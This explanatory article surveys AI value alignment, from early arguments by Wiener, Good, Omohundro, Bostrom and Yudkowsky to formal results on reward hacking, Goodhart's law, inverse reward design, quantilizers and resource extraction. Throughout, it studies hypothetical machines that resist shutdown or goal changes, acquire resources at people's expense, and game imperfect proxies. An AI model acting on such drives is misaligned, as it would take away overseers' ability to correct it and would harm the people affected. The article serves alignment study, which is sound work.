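# Formal proposals for value alignment and the early arguments about AI goals behind them

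## The early arguments about what an intelligent machine would want

Value alignment is the problem of building machines whose objectives match what people want from them. From 1960 on, a few mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers argued in ordinary prose that a very capable machine might pursue a goal its makers did not want, resist correction and seek power. Later researchers turned these arguments into definitions, games and theorems, and proposed precise designs for machines whose objectives would serve people. To judge those designs, readers need to know what the early arguments claimed and which of their terms nobody had yet defined.

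In this literature, a machine "wants" something if it picks actions that tend to bring that thing about, whether or not it feels anything. The statistician I. J. Good observed in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962) that homing missiles already behaved as if they had motives. A *final goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is something it wants because it helps with a final goal.

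### A wrong purpose and no time to correct it

In the 1950s, people commonly argued that computers must stay under human control because nothing comes out of a machine that someone has not put into it. The mathematician Norbert Wiener rejected this argument in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He pointed to programs that learned checkers by reviewing past games and adjusting the weight they gave to factors such as pieces and mobility. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such a program could beat the person who wrote it.

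1. People state a machine's purpose incompletely.
2. The machine pursues the purpose as stated.
3. A fast machine that learns will find strategies its designers did not foresee, at a pace they cannot follow.
4. So they may discover that the stated purpose was wrong only after the damage.
5. So before they start a machine they cannot interrupt in time, they should be sure of its purpose.

Norbert Wiener wrote that the purpose we put into a machine should be the "purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". In one of his examples, a bottle factory run for maximum productivity makes so many unsalable bottles that its owner goes bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. In another, a machine learns to fight from a war game whose scoring doesn't match the country's wishes, and it wins on points at the cost of national survival.

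Neither machine resists being stopped. The factory owner could halt production on any day, but he doesn't know that he should. Wiener compared this to ataxia, in which a patient with healthy muscles falls over because he can no longer sense where his limbs are. The argument therefore depends on speed and missing information, and it would mostly not apply to a slow machine under close watch, however badly its makers had specified the purpose. It also depends on the "we" in "we really desire" being a group with one purpose, which in the war case obscures a good deal of political disagreement.

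Speed matters more if machines can design their successors. Good, in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), expected an "explosion" once they could, with either Utopia or human extermination to follow, and thought the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". Three years later he guessed at 1978 for the date and wanted a single such machine under the United Nations. The best-known version comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965):

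1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again.
4. So machines would leave human intelligence far behind, and the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make.

Good made the last step conditional on the machine being "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The novelist Vernor Vinge included this condition when he quoted the passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, but the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky quoted the passage without it in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). Good did not define "docile", a word that covers most of the alignment problem.

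Step 3 also has a gap, because each machine might improve on the last by less and less. Yudkowsky compares this to a nuclear pile, where the reaction grows if each neutron leads on average to more than one new neutron and dies out otherwise. If more thinking yields only logarithmic gains in the ability to think, the explosion stops after a few rounds. He leans toward expecting an explosion, partly because human evolution did not need exponentially more selection for each gain in ability, but he treats the question as open. Good's argument is about the machines' power rather than their goals, though he did remark in 1962 that a selfish machine might not want to replace itself with a better one, so people should let it enlarge itself instead.

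### Values too complicated to write down

Yudkowsky, a founder of what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, spent the decade from 2001 arguing that the full content of a short instruction such as "Serve human beings" is very long. His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) analysed how an AI's psychology would probably differ from ours, which meant that designers could not count on a machine to fill in what they left out.

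1. People value many things, such as happiness, freedom, growth, beauty and justice, and these do not reduce to one another or to a simple formula.
2. So any accurate description of what people value is long.
3. A machine that optimises hard gives no protection to anything its objective leaves out.
4. Some human values are such that losing one of them ruins the whole outcome.
5. So an objective that is short, or slightly wrong, can lead to a future that people would find worthless.

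Yudkowsky states the second step in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given description. He predicts that even idealised values, meaning what people would want with unlimited knowledge and time to think, have high Kolmogorov complexity. The prediction rests on the metaethical view that values are natural facts about human preferences, and such facts need not be simple.

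Step 4 is the most open to objection. Take boredom, roughly the desire not to do the same thing over and over. A mind without it might explore for a while, find the best experience available and repeat that forever. Readers of Yudkowsky's 2009 essay on the fragility of value challenged him in a comment thread, *What is human morals and metamorals?*. One complained that a claim about the "vast majority" of possible optimisers means nothing until someone says how to count them. Another said that the evaluation function of Deep Blue, the chess computer that played Garry Kasparov, had 8,000 parts, yet a programmer who lost them all could rebuild something as good from the single aim of winning. Human values, the commenter suggested, might be implementation details of the same sort. The reply was that the comparison fails because in people the 8,000 parts *are* the target. This seems right as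 far as it goes, but it shows only that the list is long and leaves open how much of it a good future could do without.

In a later note on his 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky explains that the complexity of human values bears on what designers must get a machine to *want*. He insists he never meant that a superintelligent machine would fail to understand or predict those values. A machine could describe them perfectly and still pursue something else.

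Another question is whose values the machine should have. One commenter in the 2009 thread suspected that a weighted sum of everybody's morality might still horrify him, however carefully it was extrapolated. "Human values" could mean what people choose now, what they say they care about, or what they would endorse after long thought. Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), uses the last meaning and aims at what humanity would want if it knew more and had reflected further.

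### The chess robot that will not switch off

So far the danger lies in what the makers leave out. Stephen Omohundro, in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), argued that trouble would follow from harmless goals as well. He presented the argument in Memphis in March 2008 with an example that he chose for its innocence, a robot that only wants to play chess. The transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), supplies these steps:

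1. An intelligent system takes the actions in the world that are most likely to accomplish its goal.
2. A change to its own software affects everything it does afterwards, so improving its abilities serves the goal and altering the goal defeats it.
3. A robot that someone has turned off plays no more chess.
4. Space, time, matter and free energy help with almost all goals.
5. So almost every sufficiently powerful system will improve itself, protect its goal, resist shutdown and gather resources, whoever gets hurt.

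He defined these "drives" as tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", and he doubted that counteracting them would be simple. For example, if designers give the machine a revulsion against editing its own code, it might build a second machine to do the editing. He also argued that self-improving systems will reorganize their goals into utility functions, based on a theorem from economics that links consistent preferences to such functions.

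Omohundro allowed exceptions to goal protection. An agent may change a goal that refers to its own stored representation, or delete part of a goal that takes too many resources to store. In a third exception, which he credits to Carl Shulman, an agent in a conflict may gain by taking on a real desire for revenge and showing it to its opponents, because this makes its threat credible. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a page on Omohundro's website, restates the ordinary case. If someone tried to make the chess robot play checkers too, it would resist, because the change would make it play less chess.

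Real chess programs do not try to prevent being unplugged because, as Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) explains, a chess program's goal has meaning only within the space of positions and moves that it searches. Unplugging the machine is not a position on the board, so no amount of extra computing power would lead the program to prevent it. This is correct about chess programs, but it does not refute Omohundro's argument for systems whose search covers actions in the wider world, and his first premise restricts the argument to those systems.

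The two sides use "goal" differently. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong admits that the term is hard to define and settles for an informal test, under which an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. A chess program passes this test for chess positions but not for situations in the wider world. A marble in a bowl also passes, which suggests that the test is too broad for an argument about resisting shutdown.

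### Almost any goal, and much the same means

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, began using the example of a machine devoted to making paperclips in 2003. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he separated two claims that earlier writers had conflated, and his 2014 book *Superintelligence* introduced both to a wide audience. One of them, the *orthogonality thesis*, concerns what goals are possible.

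1. Intelligence, in the sense that matters here, is skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends.
2. An agent can use that skill in the service of any goal.
3. So more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal.

Bostrom allows small exceptions to the thesis. A very simple mind may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wants to be stupid will not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. He makes the further claim that a machine that only calculates digits of pi would probably be easier to build than one with humane values.

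His *instrumental convergence thesis* takes over Omohundro's idea in more careful wording.

1. Certain things raise an agent's chance of reaching its final goal, for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations.
2. They include survival, keeping the same final goal, better thinking, better technology and more resources.
3. The more intelligent an agent is, the more likely it is to notice this.
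4. So many intelligent agents will probably pursue these things, whatever else they want.

Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a felt urge. He points out that most people file tax returns without being said to have a drive to do so. Together, the two theses imply that a superintelligent paperclip maker would have reason to acquire unlimited resources and remove threats. Humans may be threats and are certainly physical resources. The machine might cooperate with them, but only while cooperation yields more paperclips. Even a modest goal may not prevent this. A machine meant to make exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep acquiring resources to recheck the count.

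That last example holds only if further checking uses up nothing the machine cares about, and other results also have conditions. Expansion may not be worthwhile for an agent with poor technology or equally strong rivals. An agent with access to good advice may have little use for more intelligence of its own. An argument that an agent will do something because it would help must always compare the benefit with what the agent gives up, and the thesis as worded leaves out that comparison.

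The phrase "wide range" also needs a definition, as do Omohundro's "almost all goals" and Yudkowsky's "most choices of a utility function". There are infinitely many possible goals, so "most" has no meaning without a way to measure sets of them, and a mathematically convenient measure may have little to do with the goals engineers produce. The power-seeking theorems of the 2020s start from a specified measure.

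### Whether a very intelligent machine would see what is right

Many people first respond to the orthogonality thesis by saying that a really intelligent being would know better than to turn the world into paperclips.

1. Some acts are right and others wrong, as a matter of fact.
2. A sufficiently intelligent being would discover these facts.
3. Anyone who fully grasps them is moved to act on them.
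4. So a sufficiently intelligent machine would act rightly, whatever goal its makers gave it.

Armstrong cites two writers who have held versions of this view. András Kornai builds on the philosopher Alan Gewirth's argument that all agents must respect one another's freedom and well-being. Mark Waser holds that any AI that starts out under mild constraints will tend toward certain moralities.

Bostrom disputes the second premise. He argues that even if moral facts exist and motivate anyone who fully understands them, a machine could excel at planning without the ability to understand them. He borrows an example from Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday. This man may be irrational, but he could still plan superbly, and a machine's power comes from its ability to plan.

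Armstrong gives the fuller reply. He concedes that the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally, because some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence and others would take five planets' worth of material to write down, so he excludes both kinds. He also declines to argue about moral realism and asks which machines someone could build. He argues that if no superintelligent machine could have some goal G, then a human society with a million years, huge resources and every incentive would have to fail at designing an efficient machine with that goal. Designers who knew that their machines tended to drift towards morality, and wanted to prevent it, would also have to fail.

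His best argument, which I think is decisive if its assumption holds, starts with an oracle, a machine that accurately answers questions about what would happen if someone took a given action. The oracle is connected to a less intelligent machine with goal G, which asks about each option and picks the one that serves G best. Together they form a superintelligent agent with goal G. Even if the oracle knows every moral truth and can recite them on request, they don't affect the agent's choices, because the less intelligent machine never asks about them.

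(Correction: the first sentence of the paragraph above should read only "His best argument is a construction.")

The construction blocks the conclusion of the moral argument without disputing its first three premises. It requires prediction and choice to be separable parts of the machine. A machine that must learn its final goal is a harder case, because its reasoning helps determine that goal. Armstrong says that his arguments do not prove the thesis for machines people could build. For those machines, he defends the weaker claim that high intelligence constrains final goals very little. This implies that designers cannot rely on intelligence alone to give a machine good goals.

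### A delivery robot with three states

A small example can illustrate the vocabulary that later researchers used to replace "goal" and "most goals". A delivery robot with one parcel is always in one of three states: at the depot, at the customer's door or in a ditch. It has two actions. It can take the short cut, which is quick but icy, or the road, which is safe but slow and where it has to turn back half the time.

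| State | Action | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depot | Short cut | Customer (probability 0.8) | 10 |
| Depot | Short cut | Ditch (probability 0.2) | −20 |
| Depot | Road | Customer (probability 0.5) | 10 |
| Depot | Road | Depot (probability 0.5) | 0 |
| Customer or ditch | Either | No change | 0 |

A *utility function* is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Suppose the robot has time for one action, and its utility is 10 for ending at the customer's door, 0 for the depot and −20 for the ditch. The *expected utility* of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

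Short cut: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 8 − 4 = 4

Road: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5

A robot that maximises expected utility takes the road. If the ditch had a utility of −10, the short cut's expected utility would be 6, and the robot would take it instead.

For tasks with more than one step, researchers usually work with a *reward function*, a rule that gives a number to each state or step. The agent is meant to maximise the sum of these numbers over time. A *policy* is a rule for what the agent does in each situation, such as "from the depot, always take the road". Over two steps, that policy earns 5 on average from the first attempt. Half the time the robot is back at the depot and tries again, which adds 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, for a total of 7.5. Starting with the short cut still earns 4, because the robot then stays wherever it ends up.

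The whole table is a *Markov decision process* (MDP), a model of step-by-step choice in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. For example, the robot has a one-half chance of success on the road whether it has failed there once or ten times.

The same example illustrates Wiener's warning. If the makers forget the ditch and leave its utility at 0, the short cut has an expected utility of 8 and the road has 5, so the robot takes the short cut and lands in the ditch one time in five. The numbers in the table are a *proxy*, the objective given to a machine to stand in for what its makers want. "Most goals" can also be defined precisely, by drawing the utilities of the three states at random from a stated distribution and calculating how often the best policy avoids the ditch. "Human values" is harder to define, because nobody can determine those utilities by inspection,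 and it is a substantial assumption that people have such utilities at all.

A formal proposal is an objective, a game or a design stated precisely enough for someone to prove what follows from it. The robot's reward table and the version with the ditch's reward left at 0 are both precise enough, but Good's "aim of serving human beings" is not.

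## What happens when an imperfect goal is pursued hard

King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and he starved because his food turned to gold too. Writers on AI still use the story to describe a machine that achieves exactly what someone asked for, with disastrous results. For example, Walsh and Osborne (2026), in *AI's 'King Midas' problem*, apply it to poorly thought-out prompts given to an advanced AI. But people leave things out of nearly every instruction they give, and usually nothing terrible happens. We can't tell from the story or from Wiener's warning about stated purposes when an omission will be disastrous.

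*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) comes close to a mathematical account of what happens when a machine pursues an imperfect goal hard. Soares gives the example of a machine told to maximise the number of human-shaped objects that show signs of happiness. The objective ignores the objects' size and moral worth, so the best-scoring outcome is a vast crowd of tiny, cheap animatronic dolls. Soares compares this to linear programming, where the maximum of a linear objective lies at a corner of the permitted region. He also quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's 2014 observation that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables will often push the others to extreme values. If the designer adds a rule that the happy objects must be real people, the machine may drug them, and if the designer forbids drugs, it may stimulate the pleasure centres of their brains directly.

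### When omitted values pay for stated ones

Russell's "often" leaves open when this happens. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, give exact conditions in a model with these parts:

- A state of the world, *s*, lists the levels of L attributes that a person cares about. Each attribute has a lowest possible level.
- The person's true utility, U(s), rises with every attribute.
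- A resource limit, C(s) ≤ 0, determines which states are possible. C also rises with every attribute, so having more of one leaves less room for the others.
- The proxy depends on only J of the attributes, where J is less than L, and rises with each of them.
- A robot changes the world step by step until the proxy approaches its highest possible value, or grows forever if it has none.

The robot lowers the omitted attributes because doing so frees resources it can use to raise the proxy. If the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest level, because otherwise the robot could lower it further and raise the proxy again.

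That may be tolerable if the lowest level isn't very low. The main theorem concerns cases where it is. It requires that, for every utility level *u*, the set of possible states with utility of at least *u* is bounded, so that nobody can push the world indefinitely far in any direction without making it either impossible or worse than *u*. The proof is short:

1. Because the set is bounded, one of its states has the highest proxy score in the set.
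2. From that state, the robot can lower an omitted attribute and spend the freed resources on a stated one, which raises the proxy.
3. So the highest possible proxy score lies outside the set.
4. A robot that gets close enough to that score has left the set, and true utility is below *u*.

Step 2 works only if the omitted attribute can still fall. If it can, the argument holds for every incomplete proxy and every *u*, however low. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, that if the set is unbounded for some *u*, a robot can pursue some incomplete proxy to the limit while true utility keeps returning to *u* or above.

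For example, a delivery company might care about speed, *x*, and careful handling, *y*. Its resources allow x + y ≤ 4, and a negative level of either is worse than the industry norm. Its true utility is 10 − 2^(−x) − 2^(−y), so each further unit of speed or care is worth half as much as the one before. The company tells its robot to maximise speed.

| Speed (the proxy) | Care | True utility |
|---|---|---|
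| −1 | 5 | 7.97 |
| 2 | 2 | 9.50 |
| 4 | 0 | 8.94 |
| 6 | −2 | 5.98 |
| 9 | −5 | −22.00 |
| 14 | −10 | −1,014.00 |

At first the proxy and true utility rise together, so an early trial would look like a success. If care cannot fall below −2, the damage stops at 5.98. True utility falls without limit only if something the company left out can get worse without limit.

The result also depends on how the attributes compete. If true utility were x + y, the robot could keep trading care for speed and utility would stay at 4. If speed and care each had their own budget, the robot would have no reason to reduce care. An omitted attribute can also help the proxy. A company that breaks parcels loses time on complaints, so even a robot that maximises speed would take some care. The model rules this out by assuming that more of one attribute always leaves less room for the rest.

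The paper's example is milder than its theorem. A recommender system has four attributes (advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being). True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The best state has 5 of each, which totals 20. A robot told to maximise only revenue and engagement ends with about 7.07 of each and none of the other two, which totals 14.1. The company loses 29% of the best possible utility. The loss is no larger because pushing diversity or well-being below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them.

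One remedy is to make the robot hold every omitted attribute at its present level. Any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is then a gain in true utility, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is hard to protect a large and unknown set of attributes. The other remedy is for the person to replace the proxy at regular intervals. This does not help if the robot might destroy a huge amount of something for a tiny gain in the proxy, and the best guarantee against such a robot is to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an *efficient* robot, which gives up omitted attributes only as far as doing so increases the proxy.

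If the robot is efficient, the person should name the attributes that currently yield the most utility per unit of resources. True utility then rises, as long as the steps are small enough. In the first row of the table, a little more speed is worth 64 times as much as a little more care, so the company should ask for speed and stop the robot at (2, 2), where the two are worth the same. If the person instead names the most and least valuable attributes each time and the robot holds the rest fixed, the process reaches the best possible state, provided that U is concave and C is convex (roughly, that each extra unit of an attribute adds no more utility than the last and uses no fewer resources).

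These guarantees require the robot to change the world slowly enough for the person to react, and not to interfere with new instructions. They also require the person to know how much every attribute currently matters. That is a strong assumption, because the model starts from the premise that the person cannot list all the attributes.

### Why almost every proxy can mislead

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, drop the assumptions about resources. They ask whether, in any Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions, a change that improves a policy according to the proxy could make it worse according to the true reward. Let J₁(π) be the expected total true reward of a policy π, and J₂(π) its expected total proxy reward. The two reward functions are *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains two policies, π and π′,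 such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Otherwise they are *unhackable*. A pair is unhackable for uninteresting reasons if the two functions rank all policies identically, or if one gives every policy the same score.

Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is safe as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. The kitchen can change the difference in value between two outcomes by at most 1, which is never enough to reverse the proxy's ranking.

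Randomisation destroys this safety. Compare a robot that cleans only the attic with one that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times in ten. The proxy gives them 1 and 0.9, while the owner's true rewards are 1 and 1.9. Skalse and colleagues prove that the same thing happens in general:

1. A policy determines how often, on average, the agent takes each action in each state. Multiplying these frequencies by the rewards and adding up gives the total reward, so J₁ and J₂ are both linear in the frequencies.
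2. If the agent may randomise, small changes to its policy can shift the frequencies in every direction the environment allows.
3. Unless two linear functions rise in exactly the same direction or one of them is constant, some small shift raises one and lowers the other.
4. So, over all stochastic policies, an unhackable pair either ranks every policy identically or includes a constant function.

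It does not help to consider only policies that score close to the best on the proxy, or only those that are nearly deterministic, because both sets still leave room for small shifts in every direction.

The original paper states that finite sets of policies, by contrast, always allow an interesting unhackable proxy if at least two policies differ in their frequencies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the condition to require that the policies' frequencies do not all lie on one line. With two policies, for example, a proxy can only rank them correctly, reverse them or tie them, and none of these gives an interesting unhackable proxy. The same paper extends the impossibility result to agents that plan with an inaccurate model of the world, and finds no matching guarantee for finite sets in that setting.

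Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned reward functions are almost certainly hackable and "so cannot be safely optimized". This conclusion is stronger than their theorem, which shows only that some change in policy would raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. They acknowledge that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking, and cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who built flawed proxies for nine settings and found reward hacking in five. Their definition also counts policies that score badly on the proxy and well on the true reward, which may be very unlikely to arise in practice. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to stumble on a solution to climate change.

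Later work therefore looks for weaker requirements. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition "clearly too restrictive" and asks for one that separates reasonable proxies from reward functions unrelated to the true one. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its corrected proxy is unhackable on a set of just two policies, a reference policy and the policy that scores best on the proxy. This addresses the main worry for someone who already has an acceptable policy, which is that optimising the proxy will leave them worse off.

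### How much optimisation a proxy can take

The delivery company benefited from pursuing its proxy until speed reached 2. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the saying that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target. Researchers have recently formalised the law to try to work out how much optimisation it takes before a measure stops being good.

According to one answer, the outcome depends on how common extreme errors are. Suppose a proxy score is the true value plus an error, and someone selects only the options with the highest scores. If extreme true values are more common than extreme errors, most of the selected options are good, and *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) finds that optimisation stays useful. As extreme errors become relatively more common (statisticians say the error has a "heavier tail"), further selection becomes useless and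 then harmful, because more of the top scores belong to options that the proxy overrates.

Engineers often try to prevent this by penalising a policy for moving away from a trusted starting point. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution differs from another. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that when the proxy's errors are light-tailed, loosening the penalty lets the best policy reach arbitrarily high true utility. When the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies reach arbitrarily high proxy reward with no more true utility than the starting point. A policy can raise its average score enormously by taking a few wildly overrated actions slightly more often, while keeping nearly all its behaviour unchanged. The reward models they measured appeared to have light tails, but they warn that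 future ones may not.

A stricter measure of distance gives a stronger guarantee. *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the chi-squared divergence, which penalizes making a rare action common much more heavily than KL does. Let σ be the standard deviation of the proxy's error under the reference policy, and let C (not the resource limit above) be the largest divergence allowed. Then the average errors of any two permitted policies differ by at most 2σ√C. If σ = 3 and C = 0.25, this limit is 3 points, so a change between permitted policies that raises the proxy by more than 3 must also raise the true reward. The guarantee depends on an accurate estimate of σ, and it fails if errors are so heavy-tailed that σ is infinite.

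When the agent is not restrained in this way, the newer results are at least as pessimistic as the older ones. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, in its model, that a sufficiently capable agent maximising a proxy will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical number of bits of information about the true reward. This is a formal counterpart to Yudkowsky's claim that an accurate description of human values is long. But the paper also proves that, under a mild condition, a proxy with even a little information about the true reward can improve on the present if the agent's capabilities are limited enough, a result it calls Goldilocks' Law.

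Even a nearly correct proxy can fail when an agent maximises it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which an agent receives a large reward M for reaching a final goal, then spends a very long time in an ordinary state. The proxy matches the true reward except that it also gives M/20 for each step spent at an instrumental goal. If M is 100 and each return to the final goal takes 1,000 steps, pursuing the final goal earns about 0.1 per step, while staying at the instrumental goal earns 5. An agent that maximises its average proxy reward therefore stays at the instrumental goal indefinitely.

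### Treating the stated reward as evidence

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose that the machine should treat its proxy as evidence of what the designer wanted, rather than as an order, and interpret it in light of the situations the designer had in mind. They assume that a designer tends to choose a proxy that leads to good behaviour in the training environment, but that it may be wrong elsewhere.

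In their model, a reward function is a list of weights on features such as steps on grass or steps on dirt. Let *v* be the weights the designer stated, *w* a candidate for the true weights, and M the training environment. Let φ(v) be the average features that result when a robot pursues *v* in M. The probability that a designer with true weights *w* would state *v* is proportional to exp(β w·φ(v)), where w·φ(v) is the true reward that *v* brings about in training and β measures how good the designer is at choosing proxies. Bayes' rule then gives the robot's belief about the true weights:

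P(w | v, M) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ(v)) / Z(w)

Here P(w) is the robot's belief before it sees the proxy, and Z(w) is the sum of exp(β w·φ(v′)) over every proxy *v′* that the designer could have stated. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate Z(w) because calculating it exactly would require solving a separate planning problem for each possible proxy.

If the training environment has no lava, no proxy would lead the robot into lava there. The lava weight then affects neither exp(β w·φ(v)) nor Z(w), so a designer's choice of 0 for lava leaves the robot's belief about lava unchanged.

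A robot that is uncertain about the lava's weight may still cross the lava. Suppose a route across it earns 10 plus the unknown lava weight, which is equally likely to be −50 or +50, and a detour earns 7. The lava route earns 10 on average, so a robot that maximises expected reward takes it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot judge each route by its worst case among a sample of plausible weights. Here the worst case is −40 for the lava route and 7 for the detour, so the robot takes the detour.

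They tested this in a simulated grid called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps had 5% lava. In the simpler versions, the robot could directly detect each type of terrain. In the harder versions, it received 50 numbers per square and had no lava detector. The designer's proxy in those versions came only from examples of grass, dirt and target squares. Robots that used inverse reward design entered lava in a smaller share of runs than robots that took the proxy literally. They also coped when lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. Every method did much worse when a classifier first sorted each square into a known type, because the classifier could label lava as a target.

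The experiment supports the inference rule under favourable conditions. A program generated the proxies, so the experiment does not show whether real designers make the mistakes the rule assumes. The robot's initial beliefs must also include something close to the true reward function. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) removes the requirement that the true reward be a weighted sum of features. A harder problem is that the cautious robot avoids everything unfamiliar, even what Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call "a giant pot of gold". They expect the robot will have to ask the designer questions.

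### Choosing at random from the best of a trusted set

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the *quantilizer*, a design that needs no theory of what the designer meant (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015). It starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. The machine ranks these actions by its proxy goal, keeps the best fraction *q* and picks one at random. With *q* = 1 it imitates the person, and as *q* approaches 0 it becomes a maximiser limited to actions the person might take.

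Its safety guarantee takes three steps:

1. The probabilities D(a) of the actions that the machine keeps add up to *q*. To make them add up to 1, it divides each by *q*. (If an action straddles the cut-off, the machine keeps only part of its probability.)
2. So its probability of taking any action, Q(a), is at most D(a)/q.
3. Let c(a) ≥ 0 be any cost that the proxy leaves out. The machine's expected cost is the sum of Q(a)c(a), which is at most the sum of D(a)c(a)/q, or 1/q times the expected cost of the trusted distribution.

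For q = 0.01, a quantilizer's expected cost is at most 100 times that of the person it is modelled on. Suppose the person has a one-in-a-million chance of choosing an action that does a million dollars' worth of damage, which is an expected cost of one dollar. Even if nobody knows in advance which action is dangerous, the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 100 dollars, and its chance of choosing that action is at most one in 10,000. A maximiser takes the action every time if it scores highest on the proxy, at a cost of a million dollars.

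Taylor also proved that no other strategy offers a better guarantee of this kind. If a strategy takes some action far more often than the trusted distribution does, all the hidden harm might come from that action. *when to use quantilization*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that machines that maximise a mixture of the proxy and similarity to human behaviour have the same problem, since they too tend to settle on one action.

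The proof requires that the hidden part of the outcome is a cost. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examines what happens without this condition. If hidden losses are limited but hidden benefits are not, either plain maximising or plain imitation has the best guarantee. If both are unlimited, only imitation has a guarantee. A trusted distribution with a good average may combine enormous hidden benefits with enormous hidden harms, and the quantilizer might select the harms. *when to use quantilization* presents this last case as the right model for a fully general, autonomous task. If the standard deviation σ of the hidden part were known, the reasoning behind the chi-squared bound would restore a guarantee. For q = 0.01, the hidden part's average could shift by at most about 10σ.

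Carey also tested quantilizers on three modified video-game and control tasks, training them on between 380 and 3,835 human demonstrations each. In all three, a reinforcement learner trained on the proxy scored well on that proxy but badly on the true measure, and the quantilizers beat it. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly outperformed imitation at making a simulated one-legged robot hop, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks. One of those was the pinball game, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. The quantilizers had to estimate the trusted distribution from a limited number of examples, and the theorem does not account for errors in that estimate.

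Long tasks pose a further problem, because a machine that quantilizes separately at each step with q = 0.01 can make a particular sequence of three actions up to 100³, or a million, times as likely as the trusted distribution does. MIRI lists repeated games among the cases that ordinary quantilizers handle badly. Quantilizing whole plans avoids this multiplication but requires a trusted distribution of whole plans, and people have no record of safe plans for tasks that nobody has done before. A uniform distribution over everything the machine could do is no substitute, because quantilizers that use one still tend to favour the larger set of options under most utility functions, as *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) proves.

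## Whether most goals favour seeking power

Omohundro and Bostrom argued that survival and resources would help with almost any final goal. Proving this requires a definition of power and a way to count the goals it helps with. The earliest theorems avoid the counting problem. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, ask what a utility maximiser would do to a part of the universe that it cares little about.

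### Taking resources from a region

In their model, the universe consists of separate regions. At each step the agent allocates resources to the regions and acts in each one, and its actions may use up resources or produce new ones. Its utility is the sum of the utilities it gives to the regions' final states. It is *indifferent* to a region if it gives every state of that region the same utility. A *cheap lunch* is a plan for one region that may need some resources, but always returns them and at some point yields more. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove three results:

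1. If the agent is indifferent to a region, and a cheap lunch there is compatible with one of its best plans, then at least one best plan extracts resources from the region.
2. If those resources would let it do better elsewhere than it could without them, every best plan extracts resources from the region.
3. The second result still holds for an agent that cares about the region, provided the gain elsewhere is larger than the most that the region's state could matter to it.

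The proofs are short, because extra resources only add to what the agent can do.

Their illustration is a universe made of bits, in which the agent's goal is to have 1s. The agent can burn a bit, which scrambles it permanently and yields one unit of energy, or use a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. Suppose people live in a region with the bits 1, 0, 1, and a second region has 0, 0, 0. If the agent gives the people's region no weight, it burns all three bits there and ends with 1, 1, 1 in the second region. If it gives the people's bits a quarter of the weight of the others, it does the same, because destroying a 1 there loses 0.25 but releases enough energy to gain 1 in the second region. If it gives them double weight, it burns bits in the second region and turns the people's region into 1, 1, 1, so it changes the people's region in all three cases.

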